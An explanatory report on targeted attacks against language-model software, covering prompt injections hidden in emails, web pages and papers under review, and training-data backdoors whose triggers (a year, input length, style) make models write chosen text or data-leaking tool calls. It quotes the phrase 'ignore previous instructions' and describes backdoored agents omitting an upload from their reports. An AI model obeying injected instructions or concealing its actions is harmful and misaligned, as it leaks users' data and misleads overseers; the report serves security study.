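# Targeted attacks on software built on language models: backdoors and prompt injections that force a chosen output

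## How a language model writes text and how other software calls it

A targeted attack on a large language model is an attempt to make it write a specific text that the attacker chose in advance, such as a link to a fraudulent website or a command to send an email. Some attackers tamper with the model during training, while others insert an instruction into the text the model receives in use. The result matters most when a program acts on the model's output before a person has seen it. Much software now works this way, including mail clients and coding tools. Both kinds of attack rely on the ordinary way a model produces text.

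### One token at a time

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Strictly speaking, the unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. Most common English words take one token each, often with the neighbouring space attached. Text in other languages splits into more tokens per word. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and takes 27 tokens. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model computes with those numbers.

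In the textbook's example, a model with a simplified vocabulary of four words is given the opening "So long and thanks for". It assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These four figures are the probability distribution over the next token. A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, most of which get almost none.

The software that runs the model picks a token from this distribution. With greedy choice, it always picks the most likely token, here "all". Greedy choice is deterministic, so the same model with the same input produces the same text every time. That text also tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most systems use sampling instead. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8. The software divides the model's raw scores by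 a setting called temperature before converting them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more even.

The chosen token is then added to the end of the text, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text. For example, after "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. The input for each new token therefore includes everything the model has written so far.

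The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a text has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, sampling produces that exact text only about 12% of the time. If each has a probability of 0.999, it does so about 98% of the time. Anyone who wants a particular sentence word for word therefore needs every token to have a very high probability.

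### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on how uncertain the model is about the next token. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. (Another base would only rescale the result.) Take four candidate tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, and the entropy is about 1.28. That is close to the maximum for four candidates, ln 4 or about 1.39, which occurs when all four are equally likely. Now take two candidates with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. The terms are 0.001 and 0.007, and the entropy is about 0.008. If one token had a probability of exactly 1, the entropy would be zero.

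Temperature changes entropy without changing the model. The probabilities below come from the January 2026 draft of the same textbook, where Jurafsky and Martin rework the four-word example at different temperatures. The last column follows from the formula.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
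| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.4 |

Someone who uses a model over a network rarely gets the full distribution. Some services return the text along with the top-k probabilities, which are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each step. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for targeted attacks that treats unusually low entropy as a warning sign. It uses the top 20 probabilities, divides each by their sum so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy from the results. If a service returned three tokens at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05, the sum would be 0.80 and the rescaled values 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. Because this method leaves out the less likely tokens, it can understate the true entropy but never overstate it. When the model is nearly certain, the omitted tokens have little total probability, so the two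 figures almost agree.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that are set during training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the correct tokens higher probabilities. The penalty at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a request to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model continued in English with text about a dog crossing the road. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples.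 In instruction tuning, a common type of fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and the model trains only on the response tokens. Later stages reward responses that people prefer or answers that pass a program's checks. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so a prompt changes what the model computes in that conversation but does not change the model itself.

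### A request from an email assistant

Most organisations that build on language models use models run by another organisation, called the provider. Their software sends requests to the provider and receives answers through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that one program uses to request something from another. The person or organisation whose software sends the request is the caller, and the whole product, including its calls to a model, is an LLM-integrated system.

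In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant for a public security contest. When a user asks for a summary of the two most recent emails, the software fetches them from the mailbox and passes them to a model, which can also send mail through a tool named send_email. The model should respond only with a summary, because the user has not asked it to send any email.

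The request that the caller's software sends has several parts. The first is the system prompt, in which the developer sets the model's task and manner. It might describe an assistant that helps with a mailbox and keeps its answers short. System prompts can be long, and the one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. The developer also describes the tools the model may use. For send_email, the description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the two inputs it needs, a destination and some content. The user's own request comes next, followed by the two emails. Strangers may have written the emails, unlike the rest of the input.

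The parts of a prompt look like separate fields to a programmer, but the model receives them as a single stream of tokens. OpenAI's format guide for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, includes a worked example. One unbroken string contains the system text, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, a question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's request to a weather tool and the tool's answer. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label gives its role. Jurafsky and Martin give a smaller example in which a two-sentence system prompt and a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* become a list of 29 integers, from which the network computes the reply.

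The role labels affect which instructions a model is likely to follow when they conflict. OpenAI ranks system text first, then the developer, the user, the model's own earlier output and, last, whatever a tool returned. Training makes the model likely to apply this ranking, but no separate component enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only ever predict the next token. A sentence inside an email can therefore shift the probabilities of the reply, just as a sentence from the developer can.

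The model's reply is either ordinary text or a tool call. The assistant displays ordinary text, here the summary. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The model generates both token by token. Many current models also write out some reasoning first, which the software usually hides from the user. Those reasoning tokens also become input for the tokens that follow.

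Suppose the user reads the summary and types "Send that to Dana". The model writes a call to send_email, with Dana's address as the destination and the summary as the content. No email has been sent yet. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model only writes the request, and the caller's own code reads the arguments, performs the action and reports the result. For a few tools, such as web search, the provider runs the code on its own machines and gives the model the results before the caller gets a reply.

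The caller's software reports that the email went out by sending a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's tool call and the result. The model then writes a closing line for the user. Each new request repeats the earlier messages, so an email included at the start of the conversation is still in the input several steps later, when the model may be writing something unrelated to it.

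The code that carries out a tool call receives the tool's name and some arguments. These don't show which part of the input led the model to write them, so a call caused by a stranger's email can be identical to one the user wanted.

### Counting attacks and alarms

Research on targeted attacks often uses three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model writes the text the attacker wanted. If a tester sends the email assistant 200 requests, each with a hostile email in the mailbox, and the model writes the attacker's chosen tool call for 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15%.

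The definition of success varies, though. Abdelnabi and colleagues report both the share of submissions that produced the correct tool call and the smaller share that also got past the contest's defences. The number of tries also matters because, with sampling, an attack that fails once can succeed on the next try. An email that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, similarly concluded from its own experiments that repeated attempts may give a more realistic picture of the risk than single ones.

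The other two rates describe detectors, programs that flag suspected attacks. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Say a test contains 50 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, and the detector flags 45 of the attacks and 20 of the harmless requests. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%.

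Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything catches every attack. Most detectors have a threshold, and loosening it to catch more attacks usually brings more false alarms. Google advises in its machine learning course giving priority to the true positive rate when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. That is often the case with attacks, but attacks are also rare, so even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. If the same detector screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1,998 harmless requests, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

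## What makes an attack targeted

A targeted attack tries to make a model output one specific text, which Pang and colleagues call the target sequence. Their category covers two methods, backdoors and prompt injections. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone places in a model's input without permission from the model's rightful user or developer.

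### The definition

The attacker fixes the target sequence before the request is made, and the model should write it only under a condition that the attacker sets. To put this formally, let t be the target sequence, x an ordinary request, A(x) the same request once it meets the attacker's condition, and M(·) the text the model writes in reply. The attack succeeds on that request if

M(A(x)) contains t

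which means that the tokens of t appear in the reply in order and without a gap. For a backdoor, A(x) is the request with the trigger in it. For a prompt injection, it is the request with the attacker's instruction added to the system prompt, the user's message or an outside document such as an email. In their appendix, Pang and colleagues write a stricter formula for prompt injection, in which the whole reply equals the target sequence. Some of their own experiments add the target to an ordinary answer, so "contains" fits what they tested better than "equals".

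Someone other than the attacker can meet the condition that sets off the attack. *ConfGuard* (2025), which proposes a backdoor detector, distinguishes triggers that the attacker enters from triggers that are common words. A user who happens to type one of these common words unknowingly activates the backdoor and may then read propaganda or misinformation.

The condition also helps distinguish an attack from a coincidence. Models often refuse requests without an attacker's involvement, so a refusal is weak evidence of an attack even if it matches the attacker's wording. A tester has to compare how often t appears in replies to A(x) with how often it appears in replies to x.

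In this report, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the output, even if they have no particular victim in mind. For example, an instruction hidden on a public web page can be a targeted attack on anyone whose assistant reads the page.

### The target alone or added to an answer

Pang and colleagues test two formats. In OnlyTarget, the model writes only the target sequence. In AddTarget, it answers the user's question normally and then appends the target. They found AddTarget harder to achieve by prompt injection. Of the four injection methods in their main tests, only the one that changed the system prompt produced it. In a separate demonstration, however, an instruction in the user's message did make the model append a web address, so the wording of the instruction may matter as much as its position. Their backdoored models produced both formats.

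They treat OnlyTarget as the default because they consider it easier and more harmful. It is doubtful that it is more harmful when a person reads the reply. Someone who asks for a summary and receives only a link will probably notice that something is wrong, whereas a good summary with a link at the end looks normal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, consider attacks more dangerous when the malicious content fits the user's request, because they are harder to detect. If a program reads the reply, the more harmful format is the one the program will act on.

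The target sequences come in three lengths. The long one is an 18-word apology for not following the instruction, the medium one is a web address standing in for a link to a malicious site, and the short one is "Trump is mediocre". Longer targets are harder to produce. If each token has a probability of 0.9, sampling produces a four-token phrase about 66% of the time, compared with 12% for the 20-token text in the earlier example. Short phrases are also more likely to appear by chance, so a tester learns less from seeing one.

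### From wrong labels to whole sentences

Researchers first used the term "targeted" for attacks on classifiers, which are programs that give each input one label from a fixed list. The attacker alters an input x into x′ so that the classifier C mislabels it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines two goals for such attacks. An untargeted attack aims for any label other than the correct label y, so C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong label y* that the attacker picked, so C(x′) = y*. For example, making an image classifier mistake a cat for anything else is untargeted, and making it mistake the cat for a toaster is targeted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner for the name, and notes that Papernot and colleagues had called the same thing "source-target misclassification" in 2016.

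*Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, notes that "targeted" also had an older meaning. In Barreno's earlier taxonomy, a targeted attack was aimed at a particular input, such as one email that the attacker wanted to get past a filter. The survey attributes the change partly to the number of labels. A spam filter has only two, so it can misclassify each email in only one way, but an image classifier may have thousands, so an attacker can choose which wrong label to aim for.

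*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes two ways an attack on a classifier can be targeted, and says that one attack can combine them. A feature-targeted attack works only on inputs that carry a trigger, and a label-targeted attack produces a chosen label. The backdoors in Pang and colleagues' study correspond to the combination, except that they produce a chosen sentence instead of a label.

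Targeted attacks moved from forcing labels to forcing sentences with work on speech recognition and translation. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added faint noise to recordings so that a speech-to-text system transcribed them as a phrase of the attacker's choice. They tried ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings, and the system transcribed the chosen phrase exactly every time. Each extra character in the phrase required slightly louder noise. They had little interest in untargeted attacks, because an attacker gains almost nothing by making the system misspell one word.

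*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) studies attacks on systems that translate or summarise text. Its targeted attack must make the output contain certain keywords, in any position. The paper leaves out untargeted attacks, which succeed if a single word of the output changes, even "the" or "a", because its method could always achieve that. A single keyword can do harm. In the paper's example, changing one verb in a German translation turns a police officer who helps protesters into one who arrests them.

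A classifier's input has a correct label, so an attack can count as successful if it produces any other label. A request for open-ended text, such as a summary, has many acceptable answers, so success instead means producing the text the attacker chose. This is also much less likely to happen by chance. In a classifier with ten labels, a random error lands on the attacker's label one time in nine. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different sequences of ten tokens, so a model is very unlikely to write a long and unusual target by accident.

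### Attacks and errors without a target sequence

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama 2, a model with public weights, with several aims. In the simplest test, they picked a list of random numbers and searched for an input that would make the model reply with it. The probability of that reply rose from 0% to 100%. This was a targeted attack even though the numbers were harmless, because the definition doesn't require the chosen output to do damage.

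A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, and the exact wording does not matter to the attacker. Liu and colleagues explain that attackers may search for an input that makes the reply begin with a fixed string, such as "Sure, here is how to", because the model may then comply. But the jailbreak succeeds whenever the model produces the forbidden content, even without those words, and fails if the model writes them and then declines.

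In data extraction, the attacker wants text they do not have, such as a secret system prompt, so they cannot choose the output in advance. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker wants to waste computing power, for instance by making the model write extremely long replies, and the content of those replies is irrelevant.

Denial of service can overlap with targeted attacks, however. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages and two catalogues of internet-connected servers for instructions to AI systems, and confirmed 15,387 cases in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. One template, found on 1,018 hosts, contains an instruction to return a fixed string indefinitely. The string is a target sequence, and the endless repetition is an attempt to exhaust the system that reads the template. Pang and colleagues' refusal sentence also deprives the user of an answer,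 although it takes very little computation to produce.

An invented citation can be an honest error with no attacker behind it or the target sequence of an attack, and a reader can't tell which from the citation alone. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, found at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Nobody is known to have chosen those false titles and names beforehand. By contrast, *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) describes how to hide an instruction in a paper so that a model asked to review it will cite a made-up study under a randomly drawn surname.

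### Exact strings, templates and properties

Targets fall into three grades, according to how much of the output the attacker fixes in advance.

The strictest kind of target is an exact string, which clearly fits the definition. Researchers count success differently even for exact strings. Carlini and Wagner accept only a perfect match. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) uses verbatim reproduction as one of three criteria. Geiping and colleagues measure how much of the target appears in the reply and average this over 50 attempts, so a partial copy gets partial credit. How strict the measure should be depends on what the attacker needs. A web address with one wrong character won't lead to the intended page, but a refusal with one word changed is still a refusal. Attack success rates from studies with different rules are not directly comparable.

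A template has a fixed part and a variable part. Suppose an attacker wants a model to write a link that contains a stolen password and points to the attacker's server. The attacker knows the server's address in advance but not the password. The definition covers the address, and a tester can search the reply for it. Covering the whole link requires a small extension to the definition, which lets the attacker fix a rule that gives one correct string for each possible password. A tester who planted the password can still check the link character by character.

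Many attacks that aim to steal data fit this pattern, with only part of the target sequence fixed in advance. For example, a hostile email might ask the email assistant described earlier to send private text to a fixed address. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Perez and Ribeiro (2022) divided prompt injections into goal hijacking, where the model prints a chosen phrase, and prompt leaking, where it prints its own system prompt. Goal hijacking in this sense has an exact string as its target. Liu and colleagues express prompt leaking as a template, with a set opening followed by a slot for the hidden instruction.

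In the loosest grade of targeting, the attacker wants any reply with a chosen property, such as code with a security flaw or a favourable opinion of a product. Many different texts can have that property, so a string search can't determine whether the attack worked, and a person or another program has to judge the reply.

Attempts to influence peer review show how uncertain that judgement can be. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research papers, found an instruction for any AI reviewer to write a balanced but ultimately good review. It was in a figure of one preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested whether such requests work by adding a hidden request for praise to two papers that a conference had rejected and having GPT-4o review them five times. The reviews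 were positive, but they were also positive without the request. GPT-4o ignored a further instruction not to mention weaknesses.

The test was small, but it shows the problem with applying the definition to properties. A long, unusual string almost never appears without the attack, so almost every appearance is evidence that the attack worked. But anything up to 100% of replies may have a given property without the attack, and the attack may add nothing. The strict definition no longer applies here, leaving only the weaker claim that the attack made some kind of reply more common. Supporting that claim takes many replies with and without the attack.

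Strict targets may also be a minority of the prompt injections people plant on the web. Khodayari and colleagues list the ten templates found on the most pages. Four are instructions to give a fixed message or send the reader to a named website, and they account for 3,293 of the 15,387 confirmed cases, or about 21%. Three others are requests for random numbers, a story about some subject or an editorial, and they account for about 39%. These shares depend on the search method, because the researchers searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and would have missed subtler wording.

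An attacker who wants output with a certain property may still have to target an exact string. Liu and colleagues search for effective injections automatically, and their search requires a specific sentence as the target. For a broader goal, such as persuading a user to reveal private information, they target the opening of a reply that would serve that goal. As with a jailbreak, the opening guides the search, but the attacker's final aim is the broader goal.

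### Who authorised the text

Suppose a user asks a model to repeat the sentence "Your account has been suspended", and it does. Another user asks for a summary of an email, but the email contains a hidden instruction to write that same sentence, and the model replies with it instead. The sentence was chosen in advance in both cases, but only the second user is a victim, because neither that user nor the developer asked for it.

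Pang and colleagues' appendix partly deals with this. It adds the requirement that the output follow the altered prompt and not the original one. The user who asked for a repetition gets what the original prompt requested, so that case correctly falls outside the definition. To apply the rule, though, one has to know what the original prompt was, and therefore who wrote each part of the final one. (The rule also fits the AddTarget format badly, since a correct answer with a link at the end does follow the original request.)

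An attack and a legitimate use can sometimes have the same input as well as the same output. One of Pang and colleagues' attacks is a system prompt that tells the model to answer everything with the refusal sentence. A company could write the same prompt to switch off its chatbot during maintenance. The only difference would be whether the person who wrote the prompt had the right to do so. A workable definition must therefore require that nobody entitled to direct the model for that request had authorised the target sequence.

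In March 2026 the chairs of ICML, a large machine learning conference, announced that they had hidden instructions in every paper sent out for review. Each instruction, invisible to human readers, told any language model to include two phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing a given pair was below one in ten billion. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

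Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. The organisers found the phrases in 795 of their reviews, about 1% of all reviews, and a person checked each one. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers involved. They estimated the probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

This works as a prompt injection with an exact target. The organisers chose the phrases in advance. The injection was triggered when a model read the paper, and it succeeded if the phrases appeared in the model's output. According to the developers' summary for the Peer Review Congress, editors know the phrases and reviewers do not. The reviewer, who was the model's user, had not authorised them.

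However, these reviewers had promised not to use a model, and the organisers were enforcing their own conference's rule. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) also notes that ICML accepts hidden prompts for this purpose. But a conference's authority over its reviews does not make it the user or developer of a reviewer's chatbot. ICML put the instructions in every paper, so they could also affect a second group of reviewers, who were allowed to use models to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers took no action against this second group. Under the definition, both groups were subject to a targeted attack. The definition does not settle whether the organisers were justified, and there is a good case that they were for reviewers who had broken their promise.

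Website owners do something similar to expose automated visitors. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 such instructions, which typically ask an AI to include a certain word in its response. They class these instructions as defensive, but an owner's right to decide what a page contains doesn't extend to what a visitor's assistant writes.

NeurIPS also used hidden instructions for its 2026 conference, and they confused at least one reviewer. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that computer scientist Sören Auer noticed them after converting a paper to another file format. Auer assumed the authors had planted them to influence the review, and initially rejected the paper. After finding hidden prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online, Auer realised that the organisers had added them and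 withdrew the objection.

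## Backdoors: training a model to give a chosen output when a trigger appears

An attacker creates a backdoor with poisoned training examples, each of which pairs a request containing the trigger with the target sequence as its response. The attacker may slip these examples into data that a developer collects, or train a model on them and publish it. Only the data differ from ordinary training.

### Poisoned examples and the training loss

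*ConfGuard* writes the quantity that training minimises, called the loss, in two parts. For a single example, let ℓ be the sum of the penalties −ln p over the tokens of the response. With m poisoned examples and n clean ones, the loss is

L = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)/m + (ℓ′₁ + … + ℓ′ₙ)/n

where the ℓ terms belong to the poisoned examples and the ℓ′ terms to the clean ones. The clean responses vary, but every poisoned example has the same response, the target sequence.

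Suppose the target has 20 tokens and the model at first gives each a probability of 0.01. Then ℓ is about 92. If training raises each probability to 0.999, ℓ falls to about 0.02, and sampling almost always produces the whole target.

The clean half of the loss keeps the model from writing the target in every reply. For the first token of the reply, a model that ignored the trigger would have to divide its probability between the target's opening and an ordinary opening on every request. The best split is half and half, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to each part of the loss. A model that uses the trigger to distinguish the two kinds of request avoids almost all of that penalty, so training moves the weights toward using the trigger.

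Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, measured how the proportion of clean examples affects how often a backdoor activates without its trigger. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times on conversations about programming tasks. In each poisoned conversation, the system prompt gives the year as 2026 and the response contains an extra tool call that uploads data to a fixed address. They counted a backdoor as installed if the model wrote that call on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

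The two-part loss gives the poisoned and clean sets equal weight, whatever their sizes. With 1,000 poisoned and 9,000 clean examples, one poisoned example counts as much as nine clean ones. An attacker who runs the training can choose this weighting. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data mixed with clean data would normally weight every example equally, as the loss in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) does. The poisoned examples then have only a tenth of the total weight, but the target output still appears in training far more often than any one clean response.

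### How often the model sees the target

If a share λ of a dataset's D examples contain the target, the target appears D × λ × E times over E passes of training. *ConfGuard* calculates that with 10,000 examples, 10% poison and 3 passes, the target appears 3,000 times and each clean example 3 times. The paper cites 2021 work by Carlini and colleagues, in which a model was very likely to reproduce a text that appeared 359 times in its training data. Comparing 3,000 with 3 slightly overstates the difference between the target and clean text, because clean responses share stock phrases that also recur many times. The comparison is most accurate for a long, unusual target.

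Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) tested such targets in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. They took 1,000 programming questions with answers and replaced a fifth of them with copies of one trigger question and its response, a short program containing a key made of random characters. A model can't predict random characters from what it has learned about language, so it has to memorise them. They trained Google's small Gemini Nano model for up to 100 passes through the data, so the key could appear as many as 20,000 times.

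The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a setting called the rank. At ranks 32 and 64, the model reproduced all 100 characters of one key. It reproduced 47 characters at rank 16, 32 at rank 8 and none at rank 4. The model did not fully reproduce longer keys. Its best results were 59 characters of a 1,000-character key and 24 of a 10,000-character key, although the paper's introduction mentions embedding responses of up to 10,000 characters.

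Lin and colleagues suggest that sampling might still produce the longer keys, because the model's perplexity on the 1,000-character response was as low as 1.12. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token, so this corresponds to an average of about 0.89. But at that average, the probability of sampling a whole 500-token text is less than one in 10²⁴. Greedy decoding can reproduce a target more easily, because it succeeds whenever each target token is the most likely one, even if some are far from certain.

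### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor has no effect on a model's score on a standard test if none of the test's requests contains the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text with poisoned documents mixed in, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing commands for a computer to run. The target output was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%. On a standard set of harmless requests, the finished agents wrote the target command in 0.0% of samples.

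In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) mixed poisoned examples into otherwise useful training data for agents. The resulting agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained only on clean data, and more than the original model. A developer choosing by test score could therefore prefer the backdoored model to the original.

Training records don't reliably show the problem either. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues did four training runs that differed only in their random seed. The final losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

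The same study shows why users may not notice the attack. The poisoned conversations kept the original closing message, which described only the legitimate work. With greedy decoding, none of the fine-tuned models' replies mentioned the upload. When the original model was given the same tool call and result, over 90% of its replies mentioned it.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also concludes that they stay dormant during normal testing. A tester who knew the trigger could expose a backdoor with a few requests, but one who didn't would have to guess among an enormous number of words, topics, styles and circumstances.

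### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare word or meaningless string, such as the letters "cf". A model easily learns to associate it with the chosen output, and it seldom appears by accident. But it looks odd to anyone who reads the request, while an ordinary word, such as a politician's name, looks normal.

Other triggers are properties of the whole request. *ConfGuard* tests its detector on backdoors triggered by a particular sentence structure or by the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. Such a request can consist entirely of common words. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses place names, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal, bureaucratic tone as triggers. All of these had attack success rates of about 100%, and the backdoors almost never activated without the trigger.

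The trigger can also come from the model's surroundings. Pallakonda and colleagues used the year in the system prompt, so a test with an earlier date would never have activated their backdoor. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, and the victim's own request supplies those paths. Their backdoor worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern.

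Models can learn meaningful triggers much more easily than random ones. In a web-browsing test by Boisvert and colleagues, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 98.2% for a trigger written as natural text and 8.4% for a string of random identifiers of the same length. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent then completed fewer of its ordinary tasks.

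Some backdoors respond to written instructions about the form of the reply, such as a request for a brief answer. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call these instructions generation conditions in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*. The term does not include software settings such as temperature. Because the poisoned examples expressed the condition in many ways, new wordings also activated the backdoor. Their method reached a success rate of 94.3% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. However, the attacks aimed for harmful answers or poor work rather than specific wording, so these results provide little evidence about forcing an exact text.

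Wen and colleagues use the length of the input, counted in tokens, as the trigger. The backdoor can respond to any input above a threshold, to lengths within a range, or to one exact length. This is possible because a language model needs information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and that information also reflects how long the text is.

To check the explanation, the researchers took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate a backdoor with a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers. When they added the same amount to every position, the model gave the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, the normal rate for that label. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens. Inputs one token away from an exact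 target length sometimes activated the backdoor, so the cut-off was imprecise.

Wen and colleagues ran their main tests on four models and all three length conditions, with success rates above 96%. Most of these tests forced a label, which is easier than forcing a sentence. The researchers also describe a conversation that grows until it passes the length threshold, and the model then writes a tool call that emails the conversation to the attacker. Nobody has to type a trigger in this attack, which they present only as a proof of concept. They also combined triggers, so that a backdoor responded only to a long input that began with "cf".

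### How much poison is needed

For years, researchers measured the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled. This suggested that larger models were safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, received about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

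The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, making the models write gibberish after the trigger. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the chosen behaviour was to comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

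However, each poisoned document contained different random tokens, so the models learned to write unpredictable gibberish, which is almost the opposite of writing one target sequence with near certainty. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model a complex plan for stealing data.

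Studies that fine-tuned models towards a fixed output found thresholds too, but in different places.

| Study | Chosen output | Poisoned examples that failed | Poisoned examples that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A fixed label | Not reported | 90 (91% success on average) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | A tool call that leaks data to a fixed address | 40 | 100 (97%) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | A similar call from a web agent | Fewer than 225 | 454 (99%) |
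| Pallakonda and colleagues | A fixed upload command beside the correct tool call | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 in most runs |

In Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use test, increasing the number of poisoned examples from 80 to 100 raised the success rate from 1% to 97%. Pallakonda and colleagues confirmed that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the data. In their tests, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Their threshold may be higher because their trigger was subtle, as 2026 differs from 2025 by one digit, but the studies also used different models and training methods.

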